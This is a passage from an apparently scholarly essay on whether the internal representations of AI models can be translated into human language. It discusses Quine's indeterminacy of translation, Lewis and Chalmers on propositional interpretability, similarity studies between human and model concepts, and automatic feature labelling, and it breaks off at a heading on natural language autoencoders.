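An activation can also contain less information than the number of bits used to store it. A model calculates its activations from the text it has read, so the same text gives the same activation, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the model has read 500 tokens or fewer, it can't have more different activations at a given layer than there are texts of that length. The phrase "the activation at the tenth layer for the last token of 'What is 36 + 59?'" is in one sense a complete description, because anyone who has the model can use it to calculate all 65,536 bits, but it doesn't explain them.

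The model may also use very little of what it stores. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers, one of its routes had to supply little more than the last digit of the sum. Saying that the sum ends in 5 picks one digit from ten, which takes only about 3.3 bits. Other bits may record tiny differences in size that never affect an answer.

### What tools and teamwork can do

People have always relied on help to get around the limits of memory. Most people can multiply two 20-digit numbers on paper, though hardly anyone can do it in their head. Diagrams also make patterns easier to see. A pattern such as "ends in 5" is far clearer in the plots that Ameisen and colleagues made of their sums than in a long list of results. A team can also divide a long argument so that each member checks one part. The team may then have good reason to accept the conclusion even if no member understands the whole argument.

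Missing concepts are a harder problem, but people have been too pessimistic about them before. McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms, and the physical world would always baffle it. The English philosopher John Locke thought human minds were limited in roughly this way, and concluded that they could never attain the true science of matter. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong.

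Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object to McGinn on related grounds. They argue that people may be able to represent a theory even if they can't grasp it intuitively. Physicists, for instance, can write down quantum theory and use it to make predictions without being able to picture what it describes. This is a good objection to the claim that people couldn't even state such a theory. It helps less with understanding a machine's reasons, because using a formula correctly may not be enough for that.

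Tools don't always bring understanding either. A permanent nine-year-old with a calculator will get many correct answers without learning why they are correct. Even if people found a way to make themselves much cleverer, that wouldn't refute Nagel's claim, because on Edward's reading, someone whose mind had improved that dramatically would no longer count as one of "us".

### Whether anything has no sentence at all

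Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, has looked for contents that human languages cannot express. In *AI and Alien Languages*, he sorts suggestions by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever about what an AI system's words might mean.

The mildest possibility is a word for an odd category, such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. An AI system might use categories so odd that people couldn't learn them in practice. Eklund doesn't count such categories as truly alien, because a word like "grue" is still an ordinary predicate, meaning that it attributes a property to a thing.

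An AI system might instead build its sentences from parts that are not names, predicates or anything else in human grammar. Or its sentences might be neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if the outputs of GPT-3, an early language model, mean anything, they might express complex constraints on probabilities. Eklund thinks both kinds of language are possible, which is a weaker claim than saying that any AI system uses one.

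Strange grammar alone doesn't make a language alien. In an example from Borges that appears in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, people say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" where an English speaker would say that the moon rose above the river. This language relies mainly on verbs, which are familiar to us. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, explains that for Eklund an alien language must differ in how it represents the world. Mahant also sees a problem with detecting such a difference. If very different grammars can express the same content, then the same grammar might express very different contents, and aliens could speak what sounds like perfect English while meaning something alien. An AI system's fluent English therefore doesn't prove that the system means what a person would mean, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that it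 doesn't.

Humans might be able to borrow even a truly alien term. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that no human language has a word for. An English speaker can introduce "F" for whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund accepts that "F" may then refer to the right thing, but denies that it represents that thing in the same way as "flurg". Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that people could borrow the way of representing too, by stipulating that "F" has the same logical structure as "flurg". If so, human languages can represent anything that any language can.

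The English speaker would know that "F" refers to whatever the angels mean by "flurg", but Richardson concedes that they might still be unable to think the thought an angel has on hearing the word. That may take mental abilities that humans don't have. On this account, the permanent limit is in the reader and not in the language. A researcher who names an unexplained feature of a model is in much the same position, but can run experiments on the feature and may learn more.

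None of these works contains a confirmed case of machine reasoning that no sentence could state. AlphaGo's 37th move doesn't provide one, because the pattern behind it may just be long or unfamiliar. The constraints on probabilities that Cappelen and Dever discuss don't provide one either, because Cappelen and Dever describe the general idea in English and mathematicians could write out particular constraints in symbols. Filcheva goes further in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* and argues that the idea of a truth with a structure no human could represent is incoherent.

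The lack of an example of an inexpressible truth isn't strong evidence that Filcheva is right. Hofweber accepts that nobody could give one even if such truths existed, for the same reason that Searle's principle looks impossible to refute. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, compares people to thinking whole numbers, which might suppose that only whole numbers exist. People might likewise mistake the part of reality they can represent for the whole. But the claim is hard to use if nobody can give an example, because an engineer who can't explain what a feature does can't tell whether it is inexpressible or whether nobody has worked it out yet.

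## The view that no translation is the correct one

Several descriptions of a feature may fit everything an engineer has seen and still disagree with one another. More evidence usually helps the engineer choose between them. But the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that rival translations of words would remain even after all possible evidence was in, and that no fact would then make any one of them correct. If the same is true of machines, there may be no fact that makes "rabbit" the correct label for a feature rather than a rival label that fits the evidence equally well.

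### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language, a situation he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses it means "Lo, a rabbit". She then points at other rabbits, and at an owl, asks "Gavagai?" each time, and notes whether the speaker agrees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine allowed her no other kind of evidence, because he thought meaning contained nothing beyond what people can observe in behaviour.

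A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part" instead. An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker's yes and no answers all fit both translations. They also fit "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. But the three translations refer to different things, since one rabbit has many parts and many stages.

The translator may not be able to settle what "gavagai" refers to by asking the speaker, because she has to translate her question first. Suppose she points to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word refers to the whole animal. But if the speaker's words for "is the same as" actually mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits rabbit parts just as well. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the translator's question, but Christopher Hookway and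 Mark Richard think that someone can always save the "rabbit part" translation by changing how other words are translated.

Quine held that the physical facts settle whatever facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about behaviour. Since those fit both translations, he concluded that no fact makes either correct, not merely that such a fact is hard to discover. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, and nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that choosing a physical theory settles the facts about trees, whereas two translators who agree on all of physics could still attribute different beliefs to the same speaker. Other critics, including Searle, found the conclusion unacceptable because it also applies to one's own language, so that an English speaker wouldn't be referring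 to anything definite by "rabbit", even from her own point of view.

Quine thought that, in practice, translators can and should choose "rabbit". This makes conversation easier and assumes the speaker sees the world much as the translator does. That assumption is sensible for another person but less so for a machine, because the researcher is partly trying to find out how much the machine resembles us.

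### A unit that responds to rabbits

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who face an opaque AI system to Quine's linguist. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on a sample of English texts and finds a unit that is active on all the texts about rabbits and on no others. "Rabbit" is the obvious label, but if the sample contains no other small hopping animals, "small hopping animal" fits too, and so does "word that rhymes with 'habit'", because all the texts about rabbits contain the word "rabbit".

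The researcher can separate these labels by trying texts on which they predict different results:

| New text | "Rabbit" | "Small hopping animal" | "Word that rhymes with 'habit'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French article about *lapins* (rabbits) | Active | Active | Silent |
| A page about jerboas, desert rodents that hop | Silent | Active | Silent |
| An essay on Sinclair Lewis's novel *Babbitt* | Silent | Silent | Active |

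Real units are often less tidy than this. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds mainly to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that other bridges can activate it too, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good label for it but not an exact one.

The researcher can also test a label by intervening. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, Claude began to write obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is better evidence for the label than the inputs alone. Sometimes the two kinds of evidence support different labels. A unit might respond to any small hopping animal but make the model write the word "rabbit" when amplified. One researcher could call it a hopping-animal detector and another a rabbit-word promoter. These labels are compatible, because a slightly longer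 one can include both facts.

The researcher can't settle the choice between labels by testing every input, because there are too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. Anyone can therefore invent a label that agrees with "rabbit" on every text tested so far but differs on an untested one, such as "rabbit, except in texts that contain a certain phone number". The researcher has good reason to ignore this label unless something in the model suggests it, and if it worries her, she can test a text that contains the phone number.

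No test, however, could count against the label "undetached rabbit part." If someone amplifies the unit and the model writes about rabbits, a defender of that label can translate the model's word "rabbit" as "rabbit part" too. But "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" lead to the same predictions about what the model will do, so an engineer loses nothing by choosing the simpler label.

Harder cases lie between these two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which more than one circuit (a part of the network) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal states under the tests that researchers use to establish cause and effect. This is the best evidence that interventions may fail to rule out real rivals, since each algorithm is a different claim about how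 the network works. It doesn't prove that there is no fact about which algorithm the network uses, because a stricter test might eliminate some of them.

A good label for an internal representation may not apply everywhere. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a representation's meaning can shift from layer to layer and during training.

### Doubts about mental vocabulary

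Some sceptics object to the words used in the translation. They may accept "rabbit" as a label for a unit but not the sentence "the model believes that the rabbit is white".

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice might remark that both knew. Bob understood that a person was asking and wanted to tell her something. He could also have looked it up. The bare language model inside the chatbot only predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the question isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He gives the example of "little", which is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known.

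This is a good argument that the two kinds of knowledge differ. It doesn't prove that a system with the first can't have the second, because a model might need something like a map to predict text about geography well. Shanahan allows that a model can "encode" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but he thinks a bare model has no way to check a sentence against the world and change its answer.

Shanahan finds it harder to say whether language models reason, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. People can trust a theorem prover because the steps of its computation mirror valid steps of logic. Shanahan says that fully trusting a language model's arguments would require finding a similar mechanism inside it, so he leaves the question of whether models reason to interpretability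 research.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his point was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He was not claiming, as some readers thought, that AI systems could never have beliefs. The word fits best where someone can find something out, for instance by walking over to see whether a pot is full. It needs fewer caveats as systems become able to process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. Many systems can now do several of these things, so his warning about the word applies less to them than to the chatbot in his example.

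Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating a model's written reasoning as its thoughts, and call the text "intermediate tokens" instead. DeepSeek had drawn attention to a moment when its R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realized something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing comparable happens in the model, which simply runs again with one more token in its input.

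That reply is too quick. Something in the activations led the model to write "aha" rather than another word, possibly a sign that an earlier step had failed. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out. But Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word alone is poor evidence, because a model that learned from human writing may be imitating how people write when they solve problems. Both they and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) cite experiments in which models trained on incorrect steps still reached correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that users can't rely on the text to learn how the model reached its answer, and they leave open that researchers may discover how the tokens help the model.

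Kambhampati and colleagues add that making the text readable may worsen a model's answers. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate tokens. According to them, DeepSeek retrained it on tidy English examples, and its answers became less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of the steps.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the most sweeping claim. It argues that words have meaning only because of their users' intentions, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. On this view, even "Burundi is south of Rwanda" has no meaning when a model produces it, so a translation has nothing to get right. Others think a model's sentences may inherit their meanings from the language they are in. Little follows from either position about activations, which aren't sentences in any public language.

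### Davidson's thermometer and Lewis's Karl

Davidson called his version of Quine's project radical interpretation. His interpreter often can't tell whether a speaker means something unusual or believes something false. A friend who calls a ketch a yawl, for example, may use the word differently or may have mistaken the boat. The interpreter makes progress by assuming that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like her own, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

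Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would remain. One interpreter might say that "Rome" refers to Rome and that "is a city in Italy" applies to Italian cities. Another might say that "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and that "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both interpretations. Davidson thought this was harmless, and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The same afternoon can be 20 °C and 68 °F, because

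$$F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32,$$

and nobody asks which number is the real temperature. People just need to avoid switching scales halfway through. Davidson concluded, unlike Quine, that there are facts about meaning and more than one way to record them.

The comparison with temperature scales suggests a way to check whether two descriptions of a machine are equivalent. If a rule converts one into the other without losing information, researchers don't have to choose between them. No such rule exists for "rabbit" and "small hopping animal", which lead to different predictions about jerboas. The same check could be applied to different accounts of how models add, such as the "bag of heuristics" and the "Clock". Showing that these are equivalent would require someone to produce the conversion rule, not just call them compatible.

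The American philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter more information. In his 1974 version, she knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six constraints. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him reasons for what he does, and his words shouldn't have needlessly complicated meanings. Lewis expected some ties between interpretations to remain, including the one between rabbits and slices of rabbits. But he didn't expect two interpretations to satisfy all six constraints perfectly while giving Karl radically different beliefs and desires. He was confident enough to say that if this ever happened, he would conclude that a constraint was missing, but that doesn't prove it can't happen.

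Chalmers stresses that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's can also look inside. For the sum 36 + 59, the answer alone doesn't reveal the method, but Lewis's interpreter could find the separate routes. "It carried the 1" would then be wrong, not just less convenient than the alternative. Quine's argument is weaker here because he counted only behaviour as evidence. Someone could repeat it with the activations included, but a rival translation would then have to fit the activations and the results of interventions as well as the answers. That would rule out many ordinary rivals, though not "undetached rabbit part".

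Lewis later suggested breaking the remaining ties by choosing the interpretation that refers to the most natural things, so that "green" means green and not "grue". This may be reasonable for Karl, but for a machine it could lead researchers to choose a natural label for a unit that responds to an untidy mixture. It seems safer to prefer the natural label only after checking that less natural ones don't predict the model's behaviour better.

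### Beliefs and goals inside a machine

Chalmers applies Lewis's project to AI under the name propositional interpretability. The aim is to use a system's mechanisms, along with its behaviour, to work out its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

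Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes that banks often refuse loans to members of some group with a system that has such refusals as a goal. If someone shows the first system evidence that refusals have become rare, it should revise its estimate. The second might start refusing more people. An engineer who calls both translations equally good because they fit the data so far is putting loan applicants at risk.

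Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as it runs. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody can produce a full log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

Philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding what an internal state represents. One is based on information, meaning what the state correlates with, and the other on use, meaning how the state affects later processing and behaviour. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy, and that use often fits several interpretations equally well. A study of a network that plays the board game Othello combined the two principles. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether a square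 held a black piece. They then changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This result is much stronger support for the interpretation "there is a black piece on this square" than the correlation alone.

To get around the objection that machines have no minds and therefore no beliefs, Chalmers proposes a broader class of "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This avoids much of the dispute with Shanahan, but it makes the claim weaker. A log that lists a "goal" in this sense wouldn't show that the system wants anything the way a person does.

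A state's content may also depend on things outside the system. Philosophers call this view externalism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers looks exactly like water but isn't H₂O. A person there could be internally identical to someone on Earth and still refer to a different liquid by "water". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend an externalist approach to AI, on which a system's states could get their content from its history and surroundings.

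If they are right, even a full record of a network's activations may not settle what those activations are about. Suppose two networks have identical activations, but one learned from records of real rabbits and the other from the records of a video game. "Rabbit" might be the right label in the first and the wrong one in the second, and the training history could decide between them when the activations can't. That history could also make Quine's problem less worrying. If a language model's "rabbit" gets its reference from the English speakers who wrote the training text, then it is no less definite than the English word, which people use without difficulty.

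Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment when they are available. When they are not, the interpreter can use descriptions that depend less on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people should judge talk of beliefs and goals by how well it predicts behaviour. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. People can use physics, as they do for a pot on a stove, or ask what the thing is designed to do, as they do for an alarm clock. For a chess computer, it's often easiest to assume that it wants to win and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this third way the intentional stance, and he counted anything as having beliefs if the stance usefully predicts its behaviour.

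Two sets of beliefs and desires may predict a system's behaviour equally well. Dennett thought there might then be no further fact about which set is correct, although the patterns in the behaviour are real. Sometimes one set turns out to be much better than the other, but he advised against counting on this.

Shanahan does not object to the intentional stance as shorthand. People say that a phone "thinks we're in the car park" without meaning it literally. He worries that people will forget this is shorthand when they talk about language models.

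Successful prediction also does not rule out the explanation "it carried the 1", so the stance is better suited to playing chess against a system than to finding out how it reached an answer.

### Better and worse translations

All these philosophers could reject the translation "word that rhymes with 'habit'" if the unit responded to the French article but not to the essay about *Babbitt*. Quine's doubts concern translations that fit all the evidence, and he would choose between them by convenience. Davidson and Dennett would compare whole interpretations and prefer the one that makes the system's behaviour more intelligible or easier to predict. Lewis and Chalmers would also require an interpretation to fit the mechanism, so they could reject "it carried the 1" even though the system's answers are right.

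Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic than Quine. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. But two explanations could still fit equally well. They say the whole approach depends on a principle of "explanatory optimism", which they present as a conjecture.

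Critics of mental vocabulary also have standards for how a model's processing should be described. Shanahan would prefer "the model encodes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" to "the model believes it", at least until the system can check the claim and revise it. Kambhampati and colleagues would want to check that the written steps lead logically to the answer before calling them reasoning. They recommend checking the answer itself to decide whether to trust it.

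A researcher can satisfy most of these people by describing the tests along with the label. She might write that the unit is active on texts about rabbits in English and French but not on texts about jerboas, and that amplifying it makes the model write about rabbits. If she adds that the model is thinking about a rabbit, Dennett would ask whether that description helps predict what the model does next, Chalmers would ask what mechanism supports the claim, and Shanahan would probably advise her to leave it out.

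## Whether human and machine concepts match

A researcher who labels a unit "rabbit" assumes that the model's concept roughly matches what people mean by that word. Existing words should cover most of a model's reasoning if most of its concepts match human ones in this way. If many don't, people will need new words, and even those may not be enough. To find out, researchers need a way to compare human concepts with a model's, which are represented as lists of numbers.

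### How to measure similarity

Researchers can compare which items each system treats as alike. They can't directly compare the numbers that represent an item, because two models may use lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one list doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

Researchers often give people an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice depends on which objects appear together, as an example in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) shows. People may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. They may not when the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Many models can do the same task. For models that can't, researchers find the two objects that produce the most similar activations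 and count the third as the odd one out.

Suppose a person and a model each rate the similarity of every pair of these four objects on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers here are invented.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Milk and wine | 8 | 6 |
| Tomato and milk | 5 | 7 |
| Tomato and wine | 4 | 5 |
| Wine and table | 3 | 3 |
| Tomato and table | 2 | 2 |
| Milk and table | 1 | 1 |

Four triplets are possible. The person and the model agree on the three that include the table, because both pick it as the odd one out. From tomato, milk and wine, the person picks the tomato and the model picks the wine.

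Another measure is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. For each item, researchers count the shared neighbours and divide by $k$, then average the results over all items. With $k = 1$, the person and the model agree on the nearest neighbour of every item except milk, so the score is 3/4.

Representational similarity analysis ranks all the pairs from most to least similar in each system and correlates the two rankings. Here the correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The score is high mainly because both systems put the table far from the food, so it doesn't show that they group the foods differently.

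### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things; the shadows correspond to the pictures or sentences a network is trained on.

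"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a similar way of representing data, because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its data, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. People also have to do many things in the same world, so human concepts might be close to the representation that networks are converging on. Colour offers some support, since the distances between colours in models trained only on text roughly match the differences people perceive.

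Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They checked whether a picture's neighbours in the vision model corresponded to its caption's neighbours in the language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

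The score is well above chance. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated systems would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. But chance isn't always this low. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated it by matching each item in one system with a random item in the other. On some measures, networks with longer activations scored higher even when the pairing was random. Deeper networks also scored higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. After correction for these effects, the trend towards a shared overall layout largely disappeared. Systems still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

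Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement between language and vision models about neighbours is fairly coarse. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photo of a car may be any other car. Among millions of items, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two language models, or two vision models, compared with each other still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between language and vision stayed stable only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

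Vague captions don't fully explain the difference. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On a standard set of labelled photographs, language and vision models agreed on the ranking of all the distances only 51 to 58% as much as two vision models did. Within single categories the figure was 77 to 85%, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the disagreement is all in the fine detail.

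Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly restored the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test when the captions were detailed and written by people, compared with 0.46 for the noisy Wikipedia captions. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation. However, Herbst and colleagues measured agreement using ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns coarse agreement and doesn't address the finding from the larger collections.

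### Odd-one-out choices by people and models

Most of these tests compare machines with other machines. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared machines with people in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They used about 4.7 million triplets of everyday objects that 12,340 people had already judged, out of more than a billion that can be formed from a database of 1,854 objects. The researchers gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures. Both models are now several generations old.

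Du and colleagues then summarized each set of choices with 66 dimensions, such as how strongly an object is related to animals or food. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. The models lacked the human dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, but had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people relied on broader ones. People can still understand these differences because they recognize all of these categories.

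Some of the gap probably comes from language models' lack of senses. ChatGPT had only short definitions to work from, and a definition of a fire engine needn't mention that it's red. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. The models matched people on aspects of meaning that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do.

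People also disagree with one another, which limits how often any model can match their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from the agreement between participants that an ideal predictor would get about 68% of human choices right. The language models it tested scored lower.

A model's choices can also look more human than its activations. Du and colleagues compared both with human judgements for Qwen2-VL, an open model. Similarities based on its choices correlated at 0.70 with the human ones, but similarities based on activations from its visual part correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two figures were almost the same. The task can matter too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3's apparent concepts shifted with the task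 used to measure them, whereas people's stayed consistent.

Du and colleagues also judged that a single label couldn't clearly explain six of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, nine of Gemini's, and four of the human dimensions. The lack of a clear label doesn't show that a model has concepts beyond human language, since some human dimensions lack one too and a dimension may just need two labels. But the method keeps only the dimensions that matter most for comparing everyday objects, so it could miss a strange concept that a model rarely uses.

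### Categories without the nuance

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also share the internal structure of human categories. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s psychology studies in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They compared these ratings with the internal numbers of more than 40 models, but couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose internal numbers they couldn't access.

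Researchers used a clustering program to group the items by each model's numbers for them, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. If a model also shared people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, its numbers for "robin" should be closer to its numbers for "bird" than those for "penguin" are. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The label "bird" could therefore name the right group and still mislead readers about which birds the model treats as central.

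Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently the groups compress information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{complexity} + \beta \times \text{spread}$$

Complexity is how much someone learns about an item's identity from being told its group. Spread is how far items lie from the centre of their group, and it is weighted by $\beta$, which the researchers set to 1. If tomato, milk and wine form one group and the table another, the complexity is 0.81 bits. Giving the tomato its own group raises the complexity to 1.5 bits but reduces the spread. A lower total of complexity and weighted spread means more efficient compression, and the models' groups had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep nuance that helps them reason flexibly.

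The measure seems to favour the models, though. It calculates spread from a model's own numbers, and the clustering program works by making that spread small, so human categories would probably score worse even if they were no less efficient for people. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that models lose nuance, but a model might still represent typicality in some way that the similarity between two words doesn't capture.

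### What a similarity score leaves open

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that two systems have the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures behind the platonic hypothesis can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain enters the same state when the animal sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent "horse" and be mistaken about the cow, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". The state correlates with the same things either way. Two systems could therefore arrange everything identically but differ in what would count as a mistake.

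Two people can also agree about objects when one of them lacks a concept the other has. A young child and an adult would probably sort glasses, jugs and bottles in much the same way. But Rane and colleagues describe how young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one say that the tall glass holds more, because they don't yet have the concept of volume. An odd-one-out task with kitchenware might never reveal this difference.

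The human comparisons also use words and objects that nearly everyone knows, because the researchers need human ratings. Nobody can rate whatever AlphaGo detected before move 37. A close match on familiar things like tomatoes and tables is therefore weak evidence about the concepts behind superhuman play. Huh and colleagues say that systems built for one purpose may not converge, since a shortcut may work better for that purpose than an accurate picture of the world. AlphaGo doesn't refute their hypothesis, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect AlphaGo's concepts to be familiar.

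### Whether scale will close the gap

Some people expect the remaining differences to disappear as models grow, while Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen them. The evidence for convergence with people is mixed. Herbst and colleagues found that more knowledgeable language models agree more with vision models, but this doesn't show that they agree more with people. Shani and colleagues found that BERT-large, a model with 340 million adjustable numbers, matched human categories as well as models a hundred times larger did. This evidence all concerns familiar material, so it can't show what happens once a model outperforms the people it is compared with.

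A better test would use a subject, perhaps mathematics, in which general-purpose models range from worse than experts to better than them. Researchers could show mathematicians three problems, ask which is least like the other two, and compare their choices with those of successive models and with the models' activations. The problems would have to be closely related, so that telling algebra from geometry wasn't enough for a high score, and the researchers would have to correct for network size. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar design for ordinary concepts, with 35,000 odd-one-out judgements from each of 77 models.

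If scale brings convergence, the models' agreement with mathematicians should keep rising after the models overtake them, until it matches mathematicians' agreement with one another. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, it should start to fall at about the time the models overtake the mathematicians.

A fall wouldn't prove that the models had concepts people lack, because they might just weigh familiar ones differently. To check, researchers could suppress the parts of the activations that don't help predict the mathematicians' choices. If a model still outperformed the mathematicians, those parts weren't responsible for its advantage. If it dropped to their level but kept its simpler abilities, the suppressed parts would be a good place to look for machine-only concepts.

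## Whether tools that turn activations into text describe the model

If a model gets worse when researchers suppress part of its activations, that part evidently mattered, but they still don't know what it represented. A model can have millions of features, too many to study by hand, so researchers often ask another language model to describe them. These descriptions are fluent and have sometimes led to real discoveries. It's less clear whether they describe the model under study, describe the text it was reading, or are just what the second model was likely to write.

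### Automatic labels

The simplest tools label one neuron or feature at a time. A language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the neuron or feature's activity in other passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) credits OpenAI researchers with automating this in 2023 for GPT-2, an early language model.

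A high score shows only that the label fits the unit's activity in the passages tested. The wrong label can fit all of those passages and fail on the next one, as with "rabbit" and "small hopping animal". According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI team pointed out this weakness itself.

Each label also describes only one unit. To learn what a whole activation contains, a reader has to combine many labels, and will miss any concept that researchers haven't found a feature for.

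### How a natural language autoencoder works

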